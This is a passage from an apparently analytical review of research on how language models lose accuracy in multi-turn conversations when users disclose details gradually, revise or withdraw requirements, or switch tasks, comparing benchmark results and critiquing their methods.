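Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for behaviour that might explain the loss. Most strikingly, models tried to give a full answer before they had enough information. In four of the six tasks they usually did so in the first turn, so only code and math had enough variation to study. In those two tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when their first attempt came late than when it came early.

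This is a correlation, since the researchers did not make models answer early or late. The problems on which models guess early may also be harder. Ending the conversation at a correct answer could also exaggerate the pattern. If the researchers measured progress by the turns that actually took place, any correct first attempt would count as late.

Training experiments come closer to a causal test. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to hold off answering in the early turns, then answer as it would have if given the whole task in one message. The model's accuracy on tasks disclosed piece by piece rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Because the training changed both when the model answered and how it answered, waiting may account for only part of the gain.

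Laban and colleagues argue that answering early is harmful because the model has to invent whatever the user has not yet mentioned. In Jay's case, it might assume that no snowballs melt and then treat this assumption as part of the problem. The explanation is plausible, but they inferred the assumptions from the models' performance and the length of their replies rather than counting them.

They also argue that models rely too much on their earlier wrong attempts. As evidence, they show that in code, database queries and summaries, the first attempt was about as long as a single-turn answer, but later ones kept getting longer. Even correct programs were longer, averaging 850 characters in piecemeal conversations and 668 in the full condition. This would happen if a model patched its old answer without removing the parts that no longer belonged. But the evidence is indirect, because a program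 can be long for other reasons.

One of the recap conditions gives better evidence that the earlier conversation does harm. GPT-4o scored 76.6% when the last message restated every piece, compared with 90.9% when it was given the concatenated list alone. The model had the same information both times, so something in the preceding conversation must have lowered its score. The cause could be the model's own attempts, the user's scattered messages, or the added statement that its previous answers were wrong.

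For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 150 real conversations for problems caused by the chatbot's earlier replies. It flagged such problems in about 14% of turns, and the researchers checked some of these cases by hand. Most often, the chatbot had kept the content or style of an earlier reply although the user had tried to correct it or add details. The results show that this happens outside simulations, but not how much of the 39% drop reported by Laban and colleagues it explains.

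Runs with shorter replies also scored higher in five of the six tasks, but in the actions task the shortest replies did worst. The researchers sorted the ten piecemeal runs for each model and instruction by average reply length, so the pattern can't be due to harder instructions needing longer replies. In code, the fifth of runs with the shortest replies scored 55.3, and the fifth with the longest scored 42.5. Failure could again be causing the long replies, because a conversation that has gone wrong continues for longer and gives the model time to produce bloated answers.

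The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Both work through a problem at length before they reply, and their replies were 33% longer on average. Laban and colleagues suggest that the extra text contained more assumptions, which the models then confused with what the user had asked for.

In the summary task, citations also let the researchers see which messages influenced the answer. After eight batches of documents, 20% of citations pointed to the last batch and 13% to the first, but only 8% each to the second and third. A requirement given in the middle of a conversation may also get less attention, though citing documents is not quite the same as following instructions.

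### Whether real users would fare better

*Intent Mismatch* objects that the simulated user is unusually passive. If a model tells Jay that he needs three hours, a real person might answer, "No, some of them melt." The simulated user usually just adds that two melt every 15 minutes, and the model may take the lack of objection as approval of its answer. On this view, part of the loss comes from simulating a user who hardly ever points out mistakes.

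Laban and colleagues saw the simulated user correct the model only rarely, and the instructions did not encourage corrections. The objection is therefore fair about the size of the loss, but it doesn't fully excuse the models. The new piece about melting already contradicts the answer of three hours, and a model that recalculated from the user's messages would need no correction.

Laban and colleagues think losses with real users are probably larger, because their simulated conversations always begin with a clear overall goal and end with all the necessary information. Nobody in these conversations misunderstands a term or gives up in frustration. Laban and colleagues also cite a study in which people who had to relay a complete instruction through a chat included all of it in only 34% of cases. Such omissions would lower success because the model lacks information, which is a different problem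 from failing to use information it has.

Other evidence suggests that real users help models by repeating themselves. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that people repeated an average of 38.8% of the parts of their goal during a conversation, and a third of their messages contained only repetition. The simulated user usually says something new in each message, so the model gets fewer reminders.

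The simulated user can also garble the task. Laban and colleagues inspected conversations by hand and found that such errors had put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of them. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), however, reports that the simulated user sometimes changed a constraint or left out a crucial detail while rewording a piece. The concatenated condition cannot reveal these errors because it uses the original pieces, not the simulated user's messages, so the researchers had GPT-5 check failed conversations for missing information before using them.

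These influences work in opposite directions, and none of the studies measures their combined effect. The experiment shows that models often fail to combine information they have received, but its 39% figure does not estimate how much real users lose.

### Newer models

Models released since the original experiment still show the effect. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the average loss was 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *Intent Mismatch* reran four of the original tasks with the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 still fell from above 90% to 48.5%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss in question answering too, and letting the models look up documents did not eliminate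 it.

Two other studies from 2026 differ on how much piecemeal disclosure matters. Both are mainly about users who change their goals, but each includes a condition in which the user reveals details without changing the goal. Chen and colleagues found that average accuracy across eight models fell from 91.7% to 55.4%, while Tack and colleagues found much smaller losses in most tasks. The table gives the percentage correct with a single message, then with gradual disclosure. The first two columns of results are averages over models, and the last is for GPT 5.5 alone.

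| Task | Laban and colleagues, 15 models | Chen and colleagues, 8 models | Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87 → 60 | 94 → 64 | 99 → 96 |
| Database queries | 88 → 36 | 91 → 39 | 80 → 76 |
| Python functions | 72 → 51 | 87 → 75 | – |
| Tool calls | 90 → 51 | 95 → 46 | – |
| Web search | – | – | 65 → 46 |
| Repairing software | – | – | 86 → 80 |

Chen and colleagues adapted their tasks from Laban and colleagues' benchmark, and their results look much like those of 2025 except in code, where GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 97% to 88%. The two sets of averages don't give a clean trend over time, because Chen and colleagues included some small, older models and scored only the final reply, whereas Laban and colleagues counted the best attempt in the conversation.

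Tack and colleagues' results are also uncertain because their test sets are small. The six-point loss in repairing software amounts to three tasks out of 50. The largest loss, in web search, comes from 100 questions, so chance alone could easily move each score by five points. GPT 5.5 scored 46% on the search questions when the user only revealed information gradually, but 57% when the user also changed details and switched tasks. The second setting is presumably harder, so the 46% score may exaggerate the effect of disclosure. The older GPT 5.1 lost only four points in search but 22 in repairing software.

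The two studies disagree most clearly on school mathematics. Both took their problems from GSM8K, yet GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 95% to 77% in one, while GPT 5.5's fell from 99% to 96% in the other. The type of task can't explain the difference in the size of the drop. The models differ, but the way the conversations worked probably matters more.

In Chen and colleagues' conversations, the first message gives only the goal, and each later message reveals one piece. Tack and colleagues use three messages. The first already contains at least one detail, and a later message can contain several. The models in Tack and colleagues' experiment therefore spend fewer turns with an incomplete problem and have fewer chances to commit to a wrong answer. This may explain part of the gap, though GPT-4o had trouble in the original experiment even when the task was split into only two pieces.

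The wording of the user's messages also differs. Tack and colleagues mostly use templates that preserve every value exactly and introduce new details with phrases such as "I forgot to mention", which signal that the model should add to the existing problem. Chen and colleagues use a language model instructed to be lazy, brief and possibly ungrammatical. Its messages are more like those of a hurried person, but the model being tested has to work out how they fit together. Tack and colleagues also used a language model to make the search questions sound more natural, and GPT 5.5's performance fell most on search. But search differs from the other tasks in many other ways, so the wording may not explain the drop.

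Information lost in the simulated user's messages probably explains little of the gap. Chen and colleagues inspected these messages and found that 98.6% of those meant to convey a piece of the task did so correctly. At that rate, about 5% of conversations with four such messages would contain an error, far too few to account for an average loss of 36 points.

The database results suggest that something else about Chen and colleagues' set-up may matter. Five of their eight models, from several developers, each solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 problems in the piecemeal condition. Their scores would probably vary more if the models were failing independently. They may all have misread the same conversations, or failed to put a complete query in the final reply, which is the only one scored. Gemma 4, one of the five, reached 64.5% after training on similar conversations, so at least some of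 the problems it had missed were solvable. Researchers could measure how much of the disagreement comes from the conversations themselves by giving one model the same problems through both simulated users and scoring its replies in the same way.

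## Experiments in which the user revises or withdraws a requirement

Three benchmarks from August and September 2026 measure how well models handle a user changing a value or dropping a condition mid-conversation.

### Replaced values and withdrawn conditions

Zhang and colleagues built IntentFlux from existing tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries, tool calls, captions and summaries. They kept each final task as it was but had the user change requirements along the way. Sometimes the user first gives a plausible but wrong value, such as a different programming language, and later corrects it. In other cases the user adds a condition and later withdraws it.

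An experiment can detect that an agent is still obeying a withdrawn condition only if doing so changes the grade. If a user drops the demand for vegan dishes in a town where every restaurant serves them, an agent that still obeys it will get the right answer anyway. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the withdrawn conditions that changed the grade when obeyed. A task can still fail for other reasons, so the grade alone does not show that an old requirement caused the failure.

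DeepSeek-V4-Flash simulated the user, writing the messages and finally asking for the answer without restating the request. The user could state at most one wrong value for each requirement in the easy dialogues, three in the medium ones and five in the hard ones. The same limits applied to the total number of conditions the user could withdraw. The actual numbers were lower. In a preliminary run on 627 tasks, the hard dialogues averaged 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn conditions.

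The main measure is the full-credit rate, the share of tasks on which the answer earns full marks. The gap is the full-credit rate in the single-turn condition minus the rate in the dialogue. Eight models attempted the same 125 tasks:

| Model | Single turn | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gap in hard dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 | 0.384 |
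| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 | 0.368 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 | 0.344 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 | 0.360 |

Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 74 correct tasks to 23. Every model did much worse even in the easy dialogues, and the confidence intervals for the drops overlap so much that the table gives little evidence of which model is least affected.

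The single-turn rates look low because captions and summaries rarely get full marks. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of the 42 caption and summary tasks, so its rate of 0.632 means it solved 79 of the other 83. It solved 33 in the hard dialogues. Faulty dialogues can explain only a little of this drop, since an audit recovered the intended final request from 95% of the dialogues.

### A dialogue of equal length without revisions

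More revisions also make a dialogue longer. In the preliminary run, the average length rose from 13 turns in the easy dialogues to 37 in the hard ones. To test whether length alone was the problem, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B a control dialogue for each of the 125 tasks. In each control, the user stated the whole final task in the first message, then spent the remaining turns confirming that nothing had changed. The control had as many turns as the dialogue with revisions, and the user's messages were about as long in total.

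The model's mean score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 in the single-turn condition, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 with revisions. Zhang and colleagues do not state the difficulty level of the dialogues with revisions in this comparison. In another experiment, the same model scored 0.367 on medium-difficulty dialogues, so the size of the drop depends considerably on the set-up.

The control rules out the number of turns as the main cause, but it gives the complete task at once, whereas the dialogues with revisions also add requirements as they go. Gradual disclosure lowers scores even when the user doesn't revise anything, so it may account for part of the 0.265 difference. Separating the two effects would require a dialogue in which the user discloses the requirements at the same pace but never revises them.

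Mathematics was an exception to the average result. On the 21 school problems, the model's score fell from 0.952 in the single-turn condition to 0.667 in the control, and stayed there when revisions were added. On database queries, the model scored 0.952 in both the single-turn condition and the control, but 0.571 with revisions.

### Tool calls and the wrong slot

Tool calling did not follow the general trend either. In the preliminary run, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score over all 627 tasks fell from 0.476 in the easy dialogues to 0.384 in the hard ones. On the 105 tool-calling tasks it rose from 0.657 to 0.705, but this difference amounts to five tasks and could be due to chance.

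Revisions still hurt performance in tool calling. On the 21 tool-calling tasks in the eight-model comparison, Gemini's full-credit rate was lower than in the single-turn condition by 0.286 in the easy dialogues, 0.429 in the medium ones and 0.333 in the hard ones. It is unclear whether more revisions lowered performance further.

Zhang and colleagues also read some of the dialogues. When the user had withdrawn something, agents often correctly left it out of the final answer. A common mistake in tool calls was to put a new value in the wrong slot. For example, if a user moves a dinner from seven o'clock to eight, an agent might book a table for eight people at seven. A low score after a revision therefore doesn't always mean that the agent ignored the change, though Zhang and colleagues do not count these errors.

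They also tested Qwen3.5-122B on 100 tasks in simulated delivery, shopping and travel services. When the simulated user changed its mind, the model's partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594, but it earned full marks on 19% of tasks either way. The drop disappeared when the simulated user restated the final request at the end, so experimenters who allow this could easily miss the problem.

### A proposal that the user accepts or rejects

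IntentFlux mixes several kinds of change in one dialogue. Intent-Eval, by Chen and colleagues, isolates a single change and runs each of 414 tasks through four matched dialogues.

In the task about the four bags, a chef buys 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. The user reveals these details one at a time. After the message about the four bags, the dialogue continues in one of four ways:

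- **No event:** the user goes on to the weight and the price.
- **Neutral clarification:** the user asks how the number of bags enters the calculation, then why it matters.
- **Proposal rejected:** the user suggests two bags and asks whether this makes sense, then tells the model to ignore the revision.
- **Proposal accepted:** the user makes the same suggestion, then confirms it. The right answer is now $150.

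The weight and price follow in every version. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers across all task types, averaged over eight models and for four of them individually.

| | No event | Neutral clarification | Proposal rejected | Proposal accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 55.4 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.0 | 60.9 | 53.9 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 58.2 | 62.1 |
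| Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 25.8 |

On average, models did worst when the user rejected the proposal, even though rejecting it left the task the same as if nobody had mentioned it. But neutral clarification alone lowered performance by 4.4 points, although the clarifying questions contain no outdated value that could mislead the model. That drop is more than half of the one after a rejection and about four-fifths of the one after an acceptance.

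Models also differ. Qwen3-8B lost almost 19 points after a rejection, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost three and did slightly better than usual after an acceptance. Sonnet's main weakness was neutral clarification in programming tasks, where its score fell from 88% to 58%. Its score stayed at 88% when the user actually changed the name of the required function, so confusion between old and new requirements cannot explain the drop.

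All these differences are small compared with the 36 points that the eight models had already lost through gradual disclosure. They lost about 5.5 more from an accepted change. If IntentFlux works similarly, much of its gap may also come from gradual disclosure, although its dialogues usually contain more than one change.

Within a single message, a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 7.5 points and an accepted one by 5.7, compared with stating the same task directly. These losses are close to those in the dialogues, so a proposal can lower accuracy even without a long conversation.

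### Old and rejected values in wrong answers

Some wrong answers clearly use a value that no longer applies. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested raising Jairus's pay to $0.90 and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered that he earns $8 more than Jenny, when the right answer was $6. In a problem about a $2,400 paycheck, Claude Sonnet 5 instead ignored a change that the user had kept. The user raised the share spent on a car from 20% to 21%, but the model still used 20%, and its answer was $24 off.

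Chen and colleagues took the tasks that a model had solved without an event but failed after a proposal, and searched the wrong answers for the requirement that was not in force. Across ten models, the rejected proposal appeared in 446 of the 748 wrong answers that followed a rejection (60%), and the old requirement appeared in 201 of the 649 that followed an acceptance (31%).

These figures don't show that the requirement caused the errors. Any mention of it counts, even in a code comment, so the figures would include a response that sets the two-bag proposal aside and then makes an arithmetic mistake. Chen and colleagues do not report how often correct answers contain the same content, so we can't judge whether 60% is high. Some of the errors would also have occurred without a proposal, since models often succeed in one run of a conversation and fail in the next. After an acceptance, more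 than two-thirds of the new errors contained nothing from the old requirement.

### Repeated proposals

A user may reconsider the same detail several times. Chen and colleagues simulated this with 372 tasks and four small or medium-sized models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-26B. Each round contained either a new proposal and its rejection, or two clarifying questions.

| Rounds added | Clarifying questions | Rejected proposals |
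|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 44.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 40.1% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The first rejected proposal caused about three-quarters of the drop in accuracy, and accuracy hardly changed after the second, though the number of rejected values kept growing. Six other models showed the same general pattern. In a further test, the user made one decision and then asked only clarifying questions. After four rounds, the four models had lost another 2.7 points if the user had rejected the proposal, and 3.5 points if the user had accepted it.

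### A change of mind after an ambiguous question

Liu and colleagues built TIDE-Bench to test ambiguous requests and changed requests, both separately and together. The benchmark has 514 database questions, each used in three dialogues. In one, the user's question is ambiguous and needs two clarifications, the second of which depends on the answer to the first. In another, the question is clear, but the user changes part of the request after the agent's first query. The third contains both the ambiguity and the change.

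Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best overall of twelve models. It succeeded in 35.9% of the dialogues with ambiguity, 45.1% of those in which the user had a change of mind, and 27.8% of those with both. When the user had a change of mind, the model succeeded only if its queries were correct both before and after the change.

It is hard to tell how much of this failure comes from the change of mind, because the twelve models never attempted the clear questions without one. The databases are difficult in themselves. While checking their materials, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash answer the original questions for 695 candidate tasks, including many they later dropped, and it got 51.2% right. The twelve models did about as well in the dialogues with only a change of mind, writing a correct final query 45–55% of the time.

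Liu and colleagues emphasise a gap of more than 40 points between recognising a change and carrying it out. They count a change as recognised if the model removed or replaced something from its earlier query, which each model did in at least 94.9% of these dialogues. A model meets this criterion even if it changes the wrong filter or repeats a mistake from its first query, so the gap includes errors that have nothing to do with the change.

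Liu and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of change is more informative. Ten of the twelve models did worst when the user removed a condition, and eleven did best when the user asked for different output. GPT-5.4, for instance, wrote a correct query 42.3% of the time when a condition was removed and 61.7% when the output changed. Removing a condition should be easier, since it leaves the simplest query. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble inferring which requirement the user has taken back. Another possible explanation is that removing a condition returns more rows, which exposes other mistakes in the query.

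In one example, two models applied a user's revision correctly but still failed because they had misunderstood the original request. The user asked which coaches had disappointing seasons between 2000 and 2010. "Disappointing" could mean a losing record overall or a poor record away from home, and a losing record could cover the team's whole season or only the games under that coach. The user meant a losing record over the team's whole season. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B both chose the losing record but, without asking, counted only the coach's own games. When the user later asked for all years, both models correctly removed the dates but kept the wrong record, so both queries failed.

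Models rarely asked about both ambiguities, even if they often asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked a question in 10% of the ambiguous dialogues and Qwen2.5-72B in 60%, but neither identified both ambiguities in more than 1.2% of them. When the user changed their mind after asking an ambiguous question, the final query was correct 6–12 percentage points less often than when they made the same change to a clear question. An agent may therefore fail after a revision because it misunderstood something the user never revised.

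### Whether models treat what was mentioned as still in force

Chen and colleagues suggest that models show "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, treating whatever the user has mentioned as a current requirement even after the user has rejected or replaced it. Experiments with small models support this more directly than the search for old values in wrong answers does.

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues in which users added and withdrew formatting rules, such as writing without commas. When the prompt contained a correct list of the rules in force, the model followed 14.8% of the withdrawn rules. When the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the model followed 38.0% of them. Telling a small model not to follow a withdrawn rule can therefore make it more likely to follow that rule than leaving the rule out of the list.

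In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect without adding any text. In their dialogues about personal preferences, one message named an old preference and made clear that it no longer applied. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old preference in 14.8% of its answers, and moving the message closer to the final question raised this share to 36.7%. GPT-4o made no such errors with the message in either position.

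Stronger models seem to rarely or never keep following a requirement after a simple withdrawal. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, asked models to write Python programs with several extra helper functions, then withdrew one of these requests. With eight such requests, the small Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function 40.3% of the time, occasionally next to a comment saying the function had been removed. The larger Qwen3-Max never included it in 600 attempts, nor did Kimi K2.7 Code in 594. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports 35 short tests on seven models, in which a model followed the old rule only once.

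Added length is a weaker explanation. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy falls by at least 13.9% as the input grows, even when models can find all the relevant information and the added text is blank or hidden from them. However, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that hiding text creates gaps unlike anything in a model's training. Adding 4,096 tokens (several pages) of ordinary irrelevant text lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy on a knowledge test only from 59.1% to 57.5%. This fits the small loss in Zhang and colleagues' control. The clarifying questions in Intent-Eval cause a larger loss, perhaps because they concern the task itself and lead the model to write more about it before it has all the details.

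The wording of a change probably matters too. In the onion task, the user proposes a change by stating that "the chef bought 2 bags of onions" and asking whether this alternative makes sense. People seldom revise a request that way, and a model could take the statement as a correction of the facts. In Guo and colleagues' preference dialogues, when the user repeated an old preference near the end without explaining why, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old preference in at least three-quarters of its answers. The figure dropped to 25.5% when the user labelled the repeated preference as a past one. Without the label, the user might have gone back to the old preference, so some of the answers that gave an old preference were reasonable.

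Models may also make errors because it becomes harder to work out which requirements still apply as the user makes more changes. In Zhu's experiment, the user withdrew only one helper function each time, but Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from 1.1% with two helper functions to 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. The number of other requirements should have made little difference if merely mentioning a requirement were enough to make the model keep following it. The number of turns since the withdrawal had no detectable effect.

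Complicated records also cause errors in models that handle simple changes well. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and a length limit cut off another nine of its responses. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the current state directly. Such a log is much harder to follow than an ordinary conversation, but a long software project could produce a similar one.

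Models can also retrieve an old value without misjudging whether it still applies. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier learning disrupts recall of newer information. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found this pattern in models that had to report the latest value of something after many updates. At first they tended to give the value just before the current one, but as updates accumulated, they tended to give much older values. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models tested, old values disrupted recall of new ones more than new values disrupted recall of old ones.

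Guo and colleagues kept length constant and found the same thing. Qwen2.5-7B was almost always right when a value never changed, but it made more errors as updates accumulated, and 331 of its 333 wrong answers were earlier values of the right item. In their preference dialogues, when the model gave an old value, a simple classifier could usually still read the current one from the model's internal activations. This fits the idea that old and new values compete when the model composes its answer. Chen and colleagues' phrase describes the resulting behaviour, but their experiments cannot distinguish between a model that treats the old requirement as valid and one that retrieves the wrong requirement.

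Some models also make the opposite mistake and discard too much. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose whichever candidate had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. After the models picked the candidate with priority, the user withdrew that priority. The models correctly switched 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept their choice only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate did. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised the latter figure to 74.5%.

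In the restaurant booking, an agent would make this mistake if it removed Casa Nina from the list when the user dropped the vegan requirement. The restaurant no longer needs a vegan menu to qualify, but having one doesn't count against it. A model that treated every earlier requirement as still in force would not make this error, so the confusion that Chen and colleagues describe can be only part of the problem.

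## Experiments with side topics and switches between tasks

Besides revising a request, a user may switch to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding one, or raise a side topic, such as parking. Tack and colleagues have compared task switches with other changes most directly. Several other groups have tested unrelated requests and small talk.

### Building a dialogue backwards

Tack and colleagues started from existing tasks that have an automatic grader. For each task, GPT 5.1 identified the goal and the details needed to reach it. This complete task became the user's intent at the last turn, and GPT 5.1 then invented material for earlier turns that could have led to that intent. The original grader can therefore mark the final answer. The agent's actions before the last turn don't count towards its score.

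If the original task is to book a restaurant in Brooklyn, GPT 5.1 creates a revision by generating an earlier value, such as New York, which the user later corrects. It creates a switch by generating an earlier task, such as finding the restaurant, that shares some details with the final one. It can repeat this step to build a chain, so that the user first looks for a place to hold an appointment, then looks for a restaurant, and then books a table.

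In one database example, the user writes, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The agent now has to count customers, but it must still apply the earlier conditions that they are women, were born before 1950 and belong to the district of Sokolov.

An invented task can add details that change the answer to the final task. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT 5.1 solve the final task with and without the added details and discarded invented tasks that changed the result. Each made-up value also had to differ from the original in only one place, so that the user's correction would clearly replace it. The user could switch tasks only after revealing every detail of the current one.

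The tests used 200 school mathematics problems, 100 database questions, 100 difficult search questions and 50 software repairs. Nine models attempted them in a single turn and in dialogues of up to seven turns, with two reveals, two revisions and two switches. Outside the search tasks, the user's messages followed a fixed script. If the agent got the first task wrong, the user moved on to the second without objecting, which a real person might not do.

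The table gives the percentage correct for six of the models, first with a single message and then after all six changes.

| Model | School mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
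| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

All nine models lost between 16 and 22 points in mathematics. The losses varied much more in the other tasks, and the zeros in software repair need a separate explanation.

### Switches compared with other changes

To see which changes did the damage, Tack and colleagues also ran dialogues with only some of them. These are the results for GPT 5.5, in percent:

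| Changes in the dialogue | School mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two revisions | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two revisions, two switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

In mathematics, two revisions lowered GPT 5.5's score by only two points, while two switches lowered it by 11.5. GPT 5.1 showed the same pattern. In database queries, both models also did clearly worse with switches than with revisions.

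The results on search tasks don't support Tack and colleagues' conclusion that switches are consistently the hardest kind of change. On those tasks, GPT 5.5 did about as well after switches as after revisions, and it did worst when the user only revealed details gradually. In software repair, its scores after revisions and after switches differed by four tasks out of 50. Adding more changes didn't always lower scores either. In database queries, GPT 5.5 scored 65% after two switches alone and 71% after all six changes, though a difference of six questions could be chance.

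Revisions did much less harm here than in IntentFlux, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The scripted user here announces most revisions with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that", which makes them easy to recognise. IntentFlux dialogues also combine revisions with gradual disclosure, and often contain more revisions.

A switch may hurt more because it makes more of the conversation obsolete. The agent has to set aside the old question, its own answer to that question and any details that mattered only there. Tack and colleagues favour this explanation, but they did not test the effects of the question, the answer and the details separately.

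One experiment tested whether the number of turns lowered the scores. On mathematics problems, GPT 5.1 scored 87% in four-turn dialogues with one change of each kind. When the user repeated earlier messages to stretch the dialogue to seven turns, the model scored 87.5%. With two changes of each kind in seven turns, it scored 82%. The extra changes therefore did more harm than the extra turns. However, the repeated messages may also have helped the model follow the requirements, which could have hidden a small drop caused by the longer dialogue.

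The order of the changes also mattered. Tack and colleagues compared mathematics dialogues that ended with a switch to those in which the user revealed or revised something after the last switch. The dialogues in both groups had six changes each, and the original problems were about equally difficult. Four models did worse when other changes followed the last switch.

The researchers suggest that the models had trouble combining details from before the switch with later updates. Another possible reason is that a dialogue ending with a switch has the current question in its last message, while in one ending with a correction, the model has to identify which earlier question the correction belongs to. The restaurant booking has this second structure, since the user asks for a booking at turn 6 and gives only the restaurant's name and the number of guests at turn 7.

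The test in which GPT 5.1 had to state the user's current intent gives more direct evidence that a model loses track of the question. The model stated the intent correctly 89% of the time after one switch and 82% after two, compared with 98% after one revision. However, the test covered only one model and one type of task, and another language model judged the statements.

Dialogues lowered scores more when the tasks were harder. The database questions come with optional hints that supply expert knowledge. Withholding these hints lowered GPT 5.5's score by 3.6% in the single-turn condition but by 9% in the dialogues.

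### Zero scores in software repair

With a single message, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 repaired 72%, 84% and 56% of the 50 programs, but after all six changes they repaired none. Tack and colleagues trace the drop to a limit on tool calls, so it doesn't necessarily show that the models misunderstood the user.

Most agents could make 100 calls per turn, and several, including GPT 5.1, used all of them. They spent nearly all of their calls searching and reading files, and less than 4% running or editing code. A score of zero therefore means that the agent did not finish a working repair, but it does not show that the agent repaired the wrong thing. An agent might keep searching because it is unsure what the user wants, or because the long record of earlier searches distracts it.

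Switches still seem to have contributed to GPT 5.1's collapse. It repaired 62% of the programs after two revisions and 50% after two reveals, but none after two switches. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 a higher limit of 200 calls because these models reached the usual limit more readily. DeepSeek then matched its single-turn score, and Kimi lost 14 points. GPT 5.1 wasn't run with 200 calls, so we can't tell how much of its collapse a larger budget would prevent. The six models that didn't score zero lost between 0 and 18 points.

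### Unrelated topics and interleaved requests

In Tack and colleagues' dialogues, the new task always keeps some details of the earlier one. But when a user turns to an unrelated subject, the agent should carry nothing over. Sinha and colleagues tested whether ten models could recognise such a change. They joined the openings of separate conversations and asked the models, at each user message, whether the topic had changed and which earlier turns were still relevant.

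The F1 score for detecting topic changes runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed changes and false alarms. On factual questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.97 and almost never listed an old turn as relevant after a change of topic. On personal chats, it scored 0.76 and listed old turns at 31% of the changes. GPT-4o-mini had the highest score on personal chats, 0.81, but listed irrelevant turns at every change, so a model can detect a new topic and still list old turns as relevant.

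Most models were worse at detecting a topic change when it came late in the conversation. Detection improved when a phrase announced the new topic, and o3's score on personal chats rose from 0.76 to 0.86. The models only had to label messages, so the results don't show how often material from the old topic would have made an answer worse.

Other experiments do measure the answers. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), an early formal study of the problem, found that many of 15 task switches significantly lowered performance. *Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) compared a history of a different task with an equally long history of the same task, both containing correct answers.

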